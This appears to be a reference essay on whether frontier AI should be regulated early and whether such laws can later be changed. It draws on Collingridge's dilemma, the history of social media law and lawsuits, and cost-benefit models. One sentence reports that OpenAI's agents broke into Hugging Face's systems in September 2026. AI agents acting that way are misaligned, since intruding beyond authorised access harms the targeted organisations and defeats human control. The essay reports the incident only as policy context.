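# The case for regulating frontier AI early, and whether the resulting laws can still be changed

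## What is an early-window argument?

In September 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened a hearing on artificial intelligence by telling his subcommittee that "if we let this horse get out of the barn," AI would be even harder to contain than social media. He and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had just proposed licensing companies that develop high-risk AI, and he wanted Congress to act "with dispatch." Blumenthal's office published the full remarks as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.

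An early-window argument is the claim that lawmakers should regulate a technology now because controlling it later will be much harder or impossible. Versions of it appear in the debates over the European Union's AI Act, over the state laws that California, New York and Illinois passed in 2025 and 2026, and over a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years.

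Most of these debates concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. Lawmakers usually identify frontier models with a compute threshold, a legal cut-off based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can count those operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

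The drawback is that the frontier moves. When California state senator Scott Wiener proposed a trigger based on computing power in 2023, his office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, cited analyses in which the computation behind the largest systems had doubled roughly every 3.4 months for much of the previous decade. At that pace, a threshold set at the level of today's largest model would be a thousandth of the frontier level in under three years. At a third of that pace, it would be a tenth.

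Preemption, the other recurring legal term, means that a higher government's law displaces a lower one's: federal law can displace state law, and state law can displace a city's. SB 53, the frontier AI law California adopted in 2025, preempts local rules on frontier models, according to the State Assembly's analysis. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it would make a good national standard, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By then President Trump had issued an order discouraging states from regulating AI.

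### Collingridge's dilemma

Arguments for acting early usually draw their theory from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology. He thought these two conditions seldom hold at once. Early on, engineers can alter a technology easily, but nobody knows enough about its social effects to justify interfering (the information problem). Later the effects are plain, but control has become "costly and slow" (the power problem).

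*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the problems with leaded gasoline. Today the harms are well known, but changing course is very hard. Collingridge attributed this difficulty to entrenchment, in which technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many.

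Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that most people who cite the dilemma leave out other obstacles Collingridge named. Competition between firms or nations can narrow everyone's attention to improving one line of development, and experts with a stake in a technology deflect criticism of it. Collingridge also studied nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, and found that long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialized infrastructure make mistakes slow and expensive to fix. Frontier AI fits that description only in part. Training the largest systems already cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023, according to Wiener's office, but a developer can change a finished model's behavior with further training.

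Collingridge's answer was to choose decisions that would do little damage if they turned out wrong, rather than to regulate early. He thought better forecasting was hopeless, because people deciding about a new technology cannot even list its possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He called a decision corrigible when people can discover and undo a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little harm while it lasts. He therefore advised keeping several options open and, where the cost of fixing an error is unknown, preferring the option with low fixed costs.

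Croy objects that corrigibility takes resources, and that nobody can estimate early on how many it will need. A planner in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have budgeted for monitoring it. When time is short, as in the race to the moon or the search for an AIDS treatment, a less flexible plan may be more reasonable. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, adds that designers need foresight to know what to keep flexible, and that flexibility does not help with some harms. Her example is a large quantum computer, which is dangerous because its core capability can defeat current security protocols.

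Collingridge had a partial answer to this. He held that one can judge how flexible a system is from the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. This works rather better for a statute than for a machine, because anyone can read in a law who may amend it, how quickly and in which direction. Judging what that flexibility is worth still requires prediction, as Croy insists, but he also thinks some effects are harder to predict than others, and that those of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

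### From the dilemma to a law

Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary regulation, complained in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) that people who invoke the dilemma smuggle in a solution, "preemptive control of new technologies while they are still young." He had a point about the logic. Written out, the case for an early law needs four premises:

1. Control of the technology gets harder with time.
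2. The harm that control would prevent is serious.
3. Lawmakers can do something useful about that harm now.
4. Lawmakers can correct a law made now as they learn more.

Therefore they should legislate now.

Collingridge's dilemma supports only one of the argument's claims, that control gets harder over time. It weighs against two of the others, because if nobody can foresee a young technology's effects, nobody can know whether the harm will be serious or which rule would prevent it. An advocate therefore needs separate evidence that AI is an exception or that its effects can be partly foreseen.

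Wiener's announcement cited early signs that language models could help people misuse biology or write working cyberattack code, and a paper in which a model generated phishing messages aimed at elected officials. On whether a law could help, it quoted Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose organization had advised on the bill. He said companies could remove most of the risk, and keep almost all of the benefit, by having clear policies for spotting dangerous capabilities and responding to them. This was his judgment, and he cited no test of it. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued in the same document that there would probably be unforeseen harms in addition to the ones people foresee. She may be right, but legislators can't use harms nobody has foreseen to decide what to write in a bill.

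The usefulness premise may be hard to meet. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, lists the kinds of issues in which risk management has tended to be more difficult and contentious. One is "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities," which fairly describes general-purpose AI.

Advocates of early laws tend to pass over the fourth premise. Blumenthal welcomed criticism of his framework and Wiener promised months of revision, but both were talking about drafts, and neither explained how legislators would fix the statute once it was in force. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, come closer to addressing the premise. They present the EU AI Act as an answer to Collingridge because it acts early and still leaves room to adapt. But the mechanisms they praise are supervised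 testing environments, help for small firms and impact assessments, which give developers flexibility under the law rather than giving legislators a way to amend it. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, describe the danger as "freezing early assumptions into law." An advocate can do without the correction premise only by claiming that the harm is so grave that even a poor, permanent law is better than none.

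AI's early stage can also be a reason not to regulate it yet. Eguiluz and colleagues quote the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which cautions against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage." The plan's argument rests on the information problem and Blumenthal's on the power problem, and the dilemma itself doesn't show which is right.

It is also unclear how anyone knows that the stage is early. Liebert and Schmidt (2010) observe in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. Blumenthal himself told the hearing that AI had been around for decades and was entering a new era, so whether the stage is early depends on whether one counts from AI's beginnings or from the new era.

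### Five ways for a window to close

Speakers who warn that time is running out may have quite different things in mind.

| What happens as time passes | Example |
|---|---|
| The technology's design hardens | Banks and hospitals build their software around one model, and changing the model would break their systems. |
| Company practice hardens | A developer plans its staffing and release dates on the assumption that no outsider tests its models. |
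| The industry gains political power | Firms that would have accepted a licensing bill when small can afford to defeat it once they are rich. |
| Someone does harm that nobody can undo | A developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and cannot recall the copies. |
| Political attention passes | A hacking incident puts a bill at the top of the agenda, and a year later legislators are busy with something else. |

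In Collingridge's original sense, entrenchment means that a technology's design has become hard to change. It doesn't cover company practices that have become hard to change, though his remarks on expert dogmatism come close to that idea. Practices are probably easier to reverse than designs, since a company can hire testers without rebuilding its customers' software.

The standard source for the claim that industry power grows is the economist George Stigler's 1971 theory of regulation, which Carvão and colleagues summarize. Stigler was explaining how regulated firms bend regulation to their own interests. Firms have a great deal at stake in each rule, while each member of the public has only a little, so firms work harder to influence the rules and often get what they want. A lawmaker can read this as a reason to hurry, though an industry can also influence regulation before it has grown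 rich.

Unlike other versions of the argument, the one based on irreversible harm does not depend on AI becoming harder to regulate. Regulators might be as powerful in ten years as they are today and still be unable to retrieve published model weights. This version needs evidence about the harm itself, and figures on how fast people are adopting AI are irrelevant to it.

Political attention fades for reasons unrelated to a technology's age. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon called the short period when a recognized problem, a ready proposal and a favorable political mood come together a policy window. News can open one. In September 2026, after reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called the episode a "warning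 shot." In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Senator Scott Wiener's office, they asked the leading companies for an independently verified agreement to pace development, so that the companies would act while governments caught up. Policy windows can reopen, so an advocate who urges action while one is open can seldom honestly claim that the chance will never return.

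These differences matter most for the promise to fix the law later. Suppose a senator wants a law this year because AI companies will soon be strong enough to block one. By the same reasoning, they will soon be strong enough to block an amendment that tightens it or win one that loosens it. Or suppose she fears that attention will pass. Then few of her colleagues will be watching when the law goes out of date. Letting a regulator update the rules without a new vote would reduce both problems, but it would also give the regulator, and whoever lobbies it, more control over the rules. If she worries instead that the technology's design will become harder to change, the conflict does not arise, because legislators will be as able to amend the law as before, although complying with their amendments will cost companies more.

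### The evidence dilemma

People easily confuse Collingridge's dilemma with another one in AI policy, the evidence dilemma. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science on general-purpose AI, gave it that name. According to the report, AI advances quickly and sometimes unexpectedly, so policymakers often have to weigh benefits and risks before a large body of evidence exists. Measures based on thin evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary but, as the 2026 edition puts it, waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to serious harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the state's expert group, adopted the term.

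Both dilemmas begin with ignorance, but they differ in the consequences of waiting. In Collingridge's dilemma, waiting leads to a loss of control, because by the time people know what to change about a technology, they can hardly change it. In the evidence dilemma, waiting exposes people to harm in the meantime, and would do so even if AI stayed perfectly easy to control. Collingridge was also describing the early and later stages of a single technology, whereas the evidence dilemma can recur with every new model, whenever capabilities advance faster than studies of their risks.

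In 2025 the experts described the risk of acting early as wasted or needless measures. In the 2026 edition they wrote that acting too early can lead to "entrenching ineffective interventions." This is Collingridge's power problem, except that the policy, rather than the technology, becomes hard to change.

Collingridge gave up on prediction and asked for decisions that are easy to reverse. The 2025 report instead describes attempts to get evidence sooner or to tie action to it. Some companies and governments have frameworks that trigger set precautions when new evidence of a risk appears. Others require a developer to show evidence of safety before releasing a model. This requirement moves toward the precautionary principle, which Thierer attacks and which holds that new technologies should wait until their developers prove them harmless.

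Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distrust calls to require evidence before acting at all. They point out that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s used calls for evidence-based policy to delay regulation. The comparison is a warning about motives, but it does not show that the evidence on AI is as strong as the evidence on smoking was. More usefully, they argue that regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and debate AI's risks, and they set out 15 regulatory goals to that end.

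Such rules come close to what Collingridge meant by an easily corrected decision. If a duty to report test results proves pointless, a legislature can repeal it with little disruption, and officials will have learned something from the reports in the meantime. The same rules protect much less against irreversible harm. If an official learns of a dangerous capability after the developer has published the model's weights, the official can do very little about it.

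## Was social media regulated too late?

Supporters of AI laws often make the comparison that Blumenthal made in 2023, which assumes that lawmakers left social media alone until the platforms were too big to control. The dates only partly support this. In 1996, eight years before Facebook opened, Congress passed the law that did most to shape American social media, and a children's privacy law followed in 1998. But Europe, Britain and Australia wrote most of their rules after 2015, and American juries first held platforms liable for harming young users in 2026.

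| Year | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (US) | Blocks most lawsuits against online services over what their users post |
| 1998 | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA (US) | Requires a parent's consent before a website collects data from a child under 13 |
| 2018 | General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (EU), takes effect | Gives people rights over their personal data, backed by large fines |
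| 2022 | Digital Services Act (EU) | Makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create |
| 2023 | Online Safety Act (UK) | Makes platforms protect children from harmful content |
| 2024 | Minimum age law (Australia) | Makes platforms keep children under 16 from holding accounts |
| 2026 | Verdicts and settlements over product design (US) | Lead Meta to change its apps for minors |

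### Two early laws

Section 230 was part of a package Congress passed to protect children online. Other parts punished people for sending obscene or harassing material, and the Supreme Court struck down two of those provisions in 1997. Section 230 was meant to get companies to help protect children. In 1995 a New York court had ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be sued for libel as the publisher of its users' messages because it screened them, which gave every service a reason to stop screening.

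*Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024), a guide written for Congress, explains how the law removed that reason. Nobody may treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, or hold it liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. Courts soon read the first protection broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that it bars suits over a service's decisions to publish, withdraw or alter content. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), a shorter summary, judges have since dismissed claims of defamation, negligence and housing discrimination. The protection doesn't extend to federal crimes, intellectual property or certain sex trafficking claims, and a service remains responsible for material it develops itself.

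Congress wrote COPPA's age threshold of 13 into the statute but left many details to the Federal Trade Commission, which can update its rules without a new vote in Congress. The latest amendments to those rules became fully enforceable in the first half of 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026). The age threshold has not changed. All 24 state consumer privacy laws now refer companies to COPPA for children under 13, and most of those states set their own rules for teenagers, with upper age limits of 16, 17 or 18.

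Congress has never passed a general privacy law. The FTC asked it for an internet privacy law in 2000, four years before Facebook launched, and the states eventually began writing their own.

### Rules that came later

Europe had a general privacy law before it had social media. The EU adopted a data protection directive in 1995 and later replaced it with the stricter GDPR. In 2000 it also adopted a milder version of Section 230, which protected companies from liability for the users' posts they hosted as long as they removed illegal ones once they knew about them. The Digital Services Act kept that rule and added duties for the largest platforms.

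Judges have begun to narrow the European immunity too. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) reports a recent ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the immunity does not apply when a service provider uses an algorithm on the information it transmits. If courts extend that reasoning to every ranked feed, the big platforms will have little immunity left in Europe.

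Britain took more than four years to turn a 2019 government proposal into the Online Safety Act. Australia's parliament passed its minimum age law about a week after the government introduced it, and the ban took effect in December 2025, when Facebook was 21 years old.

### The American lawsuits

In the United States the pressure came from the courts. Section 230 blocks most claims about what users post, so lawyers for young people sued over product design, including features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports two verdicts a day apart in March 2026. A New Mexico jury found against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and imposed a $375 million penalty, according to Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. Then a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million.

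The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn that verdict, Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported, and both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Since then the companies have mostly settled. In a school district's case chosen as an early test, every company involved settled, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta reaches settlement in Mississippi teen's social media addiction lawsuit*. The second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' claims against four companies, was avoided when Snap, the last of the four, settled on November 2, CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) reported. Roughly 9,800 personal injury cases remain, according to a Bloomberg count that Morris cites. With so many cases settling, the appeal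 in the first one may decide how far product claims can get around Section 230.

The biggest changes to the apps came from a suit by state governments. In August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). Later reports put the ceiling at $18 billion. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) describes the terms:

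- Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one.
- Meta must stop showing "like" counts on minors' posts and offer young users a feed that no algorithm personalizes.
- An independent auditor gets broad access to the company's information and may talk to the state attorneys general.

Meta denied the states' allegations. In October, a New Mexico judge also ordered the company to pay $25 billion, more than the 47 states' combined settlement, but that case concerned misleading statements about data privacy and hate speech. Meta said it would appeal, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

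### Was it too late to change the apps?

The states were able to obtain these terms, so control had not become impossible. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that Meta would make the changes "within months," about 22 years after Facebook opened. A default time limit is a software setting that Meta can change for everyone at once, so at least these features had not become as hard to change as the design of the car.

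The delay still mattered. K.D.B., one of the two teenagers in the second Los Angeles case, says she started using YouTube at three and other platforms at around nine. She was 18 when Meta settled with her. If the platforms harmed her, as she alleged and the companies deny, nothing they change now will undo it. The evidence dilemma describes this risk of waiting.

Some of that waiting came from a lack of information outside the companies. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, testified that internal studies had found young users exposed to harmful experiences much more often than the company admitted publicly. If he is right, Meta knew more about the effects of its technology than it disclosed, and a law requiring platforms to report such studies could have helped long before anyone was ready to regulate feeds.

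The money was a small part of the cost. Meta reported a net profit of around $16 billion in the quarter before the settlement. At that rate, $17 billion spread over ten years is about ten days of profit a year. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the sum was "hardly a body blow." She also thought some of the design changes would have been hard to obtain through legislation.

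Competition seems to have been a more serious obstacle. The default limit for minors falls from two hours to one if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, and Meta's payments rise if they join. Meta's chief legal officer said the framework's success depended on the other platforms following. Collingridge also named this obstacle, which has little to do with a technology's age. A platform that limits teenagers' time on its own in 2026 risks losing them to rivals, as it would have in 2012.

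The late remedy is still incomplete. Florida rejected the settlement as insufficient, parents can switch off the main limits, and nobody yet knows whether children will be better off. But the evidence that regulation was late and costly is much stronger than the evidence that it came too late.

### The early law that stuck

Critics of Section 230 draw a different lesson, that Congress acted too early and then could not undo its decision. In 1996 legislators were thinking about message boards and indecent material, and they could not have weighed the effects of a feed that picks what a child sees next. Judge Robert Katzmann wrote in a 2019 case against Facebook that courts had applied the immunity to "activities that were undreamt of in 1996." Justice Clarence Thomas wrote a year later that a modest reading of the text was "a far cry from what has prevailed in court."

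By January 2024 Congress had amended Section 230 only twice. In 1998 it required services to tell customers about parental controls, and in 2018 it made an exception for some cases involving prostitution or sex trafficking. Over the same years, companies and their users came to rely on the immunity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Section 230* (2025) that the law protects services "from email to Yelp to Etsy." The law became entrenched partly because it did what Congress intended. Schonander and MacCarthy call the immunity a mistake, but they write that people widely credit it with making the modern internet possible.

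Reliance doesn't fully explain why the law is hard to change. Brannon and Holmes describe some reform bills that would narrow the immunity so that platforms take down more content, and others that would narrow it so that they take down less. A legislature split in this way may leave alone even a law that could be changed with little disruption. If Congress did repeal the whole section, the First Amendment might still block some suits over what platforms host or remove.

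Two other early laws were easier to change. The EU replaced its 1995 privacy directive, and the FTC has revised its rules under COPPA. It probably helped that COPPA gave a regulator the power to revise the rules, which Section 230 did not. It may also matter whether a law grants an immunity or imposes a duty, because companies have a reason to defend an immunity but would usually welcome the removal of a duty. If so, early duties are more likely to be weakened than to become entrenched.

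COPPA's age threshold of 13 has also been hard to change. Congress chose it before social media existed, but it still determines which children federal privacy law protects, and a state that wants to protect a 14-year-old has to write its own rule. Meta's policy bars children under 13 from Facebook and Instagram, but some register with a false birth date. In the case that ended in the August settlement, the states accused Meta of breaking COPPA by relying on the ages that users reported, according to *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections* (Smalley, 2026).

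### What Congress did with its chances

Perhaps timing had little to do with how social media was regulated. Congress could have passed a privacy law in 2000, before the companies that later dominated social media existed, and a child safety law in 2024. The bill with the best chance was the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care (a "duty of care") to design their features to prevent listed harms to minors. The Senate passed it overwhelmingly in 2024, but it then stalled, as Connecticut Public's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026) recounts.

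In June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 votes to 117, but without the duty of care (Stanciuc 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The Senate sponsors, Blumenthal and the Republican Marsha Blackburn, said they would not support a bill that lacked it. On September 30 Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass his version by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and the Republican Rand Paul blocked it. Paul argued that platforms facing such a duty would restrict lawful speech to avoid being sued (Biometric Update, *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*). The American Civil Liberties Union opposes both bills on free speech grounds. After the November elections, the National Law Review reported that Congress had enacted none of the bills on minors online that it considered in 2026.

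These objections concern speech and legal design. They would have been as strong in 2005, and they don't depend on the technology being hard to change. The EU, Britain and Australia passed laws regulating the same companies when those companies were just as old. Congress can pass some laws about platforms too. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent.

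One weakness of the comparison between countries is that Meta and Google are foreign companies in Canberra and Brussels, but in Washington they are among the largest American firms, with money to spend on lobbying. If their growing wealth helped stop the bills, politics and timing are not separate explanations, because the delay gave the industry time to grow strong. It is impossible to tell from the votes and speeches of 2024 to 2026 how much of the resistance came from the companies and how much from sincere worry about censorship. Still, the social media industry can't explain the failure in 2000, because it didn't exist yet.

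### Were governments ever behind?

These arguments all assume that government responds to technology after it appears, whether early or late. Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm reject that assumption in *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023). They borrow the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff's term "law-lag narrative" for the belief that technology races ahead while law struggles to catch up. Blumenthal's image of the escaping horse is a clear example. Doezema and Frahm argue that governments fostered the technology and created the conditions in which it developed. They cite the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on American public investment behind breakthrough technologies, including the internet.

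Section 230 fits their argument well. One of its stated aims is to promote the free development of the internet, so the immunity was industrial policy as well as child protection. A senator who complains today that lawmakers ignored social media is leaving out this immunity, which was one of the most helpful things they did for it.

Doezema and Frahm's evidence on AI is weaker. They list national AI strategies since 2017, tax breaks, and a $140 million investment by the US National Science Foundation in seven research institutes. These programs show that governments wanted AI to grow. But the institutes together cost no more than one of the largest training runs of the year they were funded, and private companies paid for those runs. The article therefore overstates policymakers' role when it calls ChatGPT their "offspring".

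Their objection does not refute one part of the early-window argument. A government can promote an industry for 20 years and then find it hard to control, and the promotion may well be the reason. But the objection does mean that governments cannot excuse themselves by saying they had no influence on the technology while it was young. Legislators who want to act early on AI could start with the decisions their governments already make, including those on subsidies and purchasing.

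### What carries over to AI

If the law came too late for social media, that is a reason to act early on AI. The Meta case suggests starting with disclosure, because outsiders lacked the companies' own evidence for so long. The history of Section 230 is a reason to avoid granting legal protections early, and to let someone revise early rules without waiting for the legislature. If the problem was that Congress failed to pass a bill, moving faster would not help much, and a senator would do better to look for a bill that can survive the free speech objection and the split between the House and Senate.

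Frontier AI differs from social media in ways that affect each of these lessons. Only a few companies can build frontier models, which advocates sometimes say makes them easier to supervise. But social media is also concentrated: the Meta settlement identifies four companies as the core of the industry, yet the states could get only one of them to sign.

The cost of training is a bigger difference. Facebook started in a college dormitory, and no official in 2004 could have known to watch it. A training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars is much harder to miss, and a government can find out about it before the product has any users. Early rules therefore have a clearer target in AI than they would have had in social media. That spending also gives developers and their investors more to lose from a rule that delays a release.

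AI companies also start without clear immunity. Schonander and MacCarthy write that people generally accept that Section 230 does not apply to companies offering generative AI, because the law protects users' speech and these companies' models help produce the content. The statute's wording supports this view, since anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information counts as its provider. A chatbot that mostly repeats other people's web pages would be a harder case, and courts may disagree about it. People have sued AI companies for defamation and wrongful death, and one of those cases has settled. OpenAI faces several suits, some from state attorneys general, over the risks that ChatGPT's design may pose to children, according to UA.News' *Snap settles lawsuit over alleged harm to teenagers' mental health*.

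Courts can reach AI companies much earlier in the technology's life than they reached Facebook, with no new law from Congress. But these lawsuits mostly follow an injury, and they need a plaintiff who can trace it to a product. They work better for a teenager harmed by a chatbot than for the victim of a cyberattack by a criminal who downloaded a model. Meta could promise to fix Instagram because Instagram runs on Meta's own computers. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot promise to fix the copies other people have downloaded, so the late repairs of 2026 offer little comfort about such models.

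## When is acting early better than waiting?

A legislator who acts early may pass a law that turns out to be unnecessary and that nobody can repeal. If she waits, the harm may happen first, and no later law will reverse it. Which risk she should take depends on how likely the harm is, how much damage delay would do and how easily a later legislature could undo the law.

### A small decision model

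The following model is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. Only the proportions between them matter.

- **p** is the chance that the harm proves serious.
- **c** is the cost of a law now.
- **r** is the lasting cost if the law proves needless but nobody can undo it.
- **D** is the extra harm from acting late, if the harm is serious.
- **q** is the chance that the early law works.

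If the legislature waits, it suffers D when the harm proves serious and loses nothing otherwise, so waiting costs p × D on average. If it acts, it pays c whatever happens. It also pays r when the harm proves minor, which has a chance of 1 − p. And it still suffers D when the harm is serious and the law fails, which has a chance of p × (1 − q). Acting early wins when these three costs add up to less than p × D. Collecting the terms that contain p on one side gives the condition:

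p > (c + r) / (qD + r)

An early law loses c + r if the harm proves minor and gains qD − c on average if it proves serious. It therefore breaks even when p, the probability of serious harm, equals (c + r)/(qD + r).

The table sets c at 1 throughout.

| Case | D | q | r | Act early if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay is very costly, and a later legislature can undo the law for free | 50 | 1 | 0 | 2% |
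| The same, but nobody can undo the law | 50 | 1 | 10 | 18% |
| Nobody can undo the law, and it has only an even chance of working | 50 | 0.5 | 10 | 31% |
| Nobody can undo the law, and delay costs little | 5 | 1 | 10 | 73% |

The first two laws do the same good and impose the same initial burden, but the second needs about nine times as much evidence because people are stuck with it if it turns out to be a mistake. How much evidence a law needs therefore depends on how easily it can be changed. The law in the last row would need a probability of 20% instead of 73% if people could undo it without any loss.

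Some advocates would reply that the harm is so grave that flexibility hardly matters. In the formula, a large enough harm can make up for inflexibility, but D would have to rise from 50 to 500 to bring the 18% bar back down to about 2% while r stays at 10. An advocate who can't promise a flexible law therefore has to show that delay would be ten times as damaging.

The model is crude. It treats the decision as a single choice, though a legislature can reconsider every year. It assumes that a failed law leaves nothing behind. If a failed law were as hard to remove as a needless one, the threshold in the third row would rise from 31% to 37%. The model also ignores the cost of a late law and assumes that waiting reveals whether the harm is serious.

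Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists whom Casper and colleagues quote, think that estimating p, the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI, is meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that p is 15%. But a legislator who can't choose between 5% and 25% can still decide to act if the bar is 2%, since both estimates exceed it, though not if the bar is 18%. Flexible laws lower the bar, so they also suit people who don't trust their own estimates.

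### Choices that nobody can undo

Economists have studied decisions of this kind since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry reached a similar result in a paper on investment. In the standard example, a government deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam can still build the dam next year if it waits, but it cannot get the valley back once it is flooded.

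Suppose the dam is worth 10, and the valley will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with equal chances. The valley is worth 9 on average, so a planner who looks only at averages builds the dam. A planner who waits to find out builds the dam half the time, keeps the valley the other half, and gets 14 on average. Waiting is better unless delay reduces that average by more than 4. Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value. A reading list from Syracuse University's Maxwell School sums up Arrow and Fisher's lesson: irreversible conversions should go more slowly when people are unsure what they will lose.

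Advocates of early AI regulation worry that releasing a dangerous model's weights can't be undone, while opponents have the same worry about passing a statute. The economist Charles Sims, writing about environmental policy, argues that irreversible damage justifies stricter rules than would otherwise be best, while sunk costs and political inflexibility justify looser ones. He reports that the second effect is often larger. Part of that result comes from physical investment, such as the equipment a coal plant must install to meet a pollution limit, and a duty to publish a safety plan requires far less investment. His point about political inflexibility applies to AI laws without much change.

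The argument for waiting also assumes that people will learn something in the meantime. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, warns that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve people's ignorance. A legislature that postpones a decision for five years without arranging for anyone to study the question would waste the benefit of waiting.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

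### How people learn about a risk

Much of the recent economics of AI regulation depends on how people learn about the technology's risks. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one, such as generative AI. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some industries would be unable to switch back. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it seem less likely. In the model, the best plan is to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, then add others as confidence grows.

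One numerical example assumes a 20% chance of disaster, which would strike after an average of 20 years. When it strikes, half of the industries using AI cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times an industry's output. On these assumptions, 20 years without a disaster would reduce its estimated chance from 20% to about 8%. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

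In the model, a more powerful technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with its power. When the long-run gains are very large, postponing them for a few years sacrifices little by comparison. Private firms adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. The economists suggest taxes that differ by industry, or a ban on the most dangerous uses until the technology has a record of safety, and they want regulators to update such policies as they learn.

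Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat these conclusions with caution, since they depend on several assumptions. They assume that people care only about average outcomes, not about risk itself. They leave out rules that directly prevent misuse, and such rules could make faster adoption the better choice. Most importantly, they assume that knowledge comes with time, no matter how few people use the technology.

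Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that last assumption. In his model, harm comes to light only when people use AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose that using AI for one period brings a benefit of 1, but has a 35% chance of being harmful and doing damage of 4. A planner who considers only that period should refuse, because the expected result is a loss of 0.4. But after one period of full use, the planner knows whether AI is harmful. There is a 65% chance that it isn't, and people can then enjoy the benefit again in the next period, which adds 0.65 on average. That is more than the expected loss of 0.4, so trying AI is better than refusing it, provided that people can stop using it if it proves harmful.

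When AI use can't be stopped once it starts, Gans finds that the prospect of learning more should make a planner who was inclined to adopt AI more careful. It may also give a planner who was inclined to refuse a reason to allow a little use in order to learn.

Gans calls the other kind of discovery "lab learning". He thinks it works well for products such as drugs and building materials, but less well where people change their behavior in response to the product, as with a social media algorithm that seems innocuous at first but has broader effects once people are using it. Frontier AI raises both kinds of question. Testers can try to find out before release whether a model helps an amateur attack a computer network, but they can hardly learn by then what ten years of talking to chatbots does to children.

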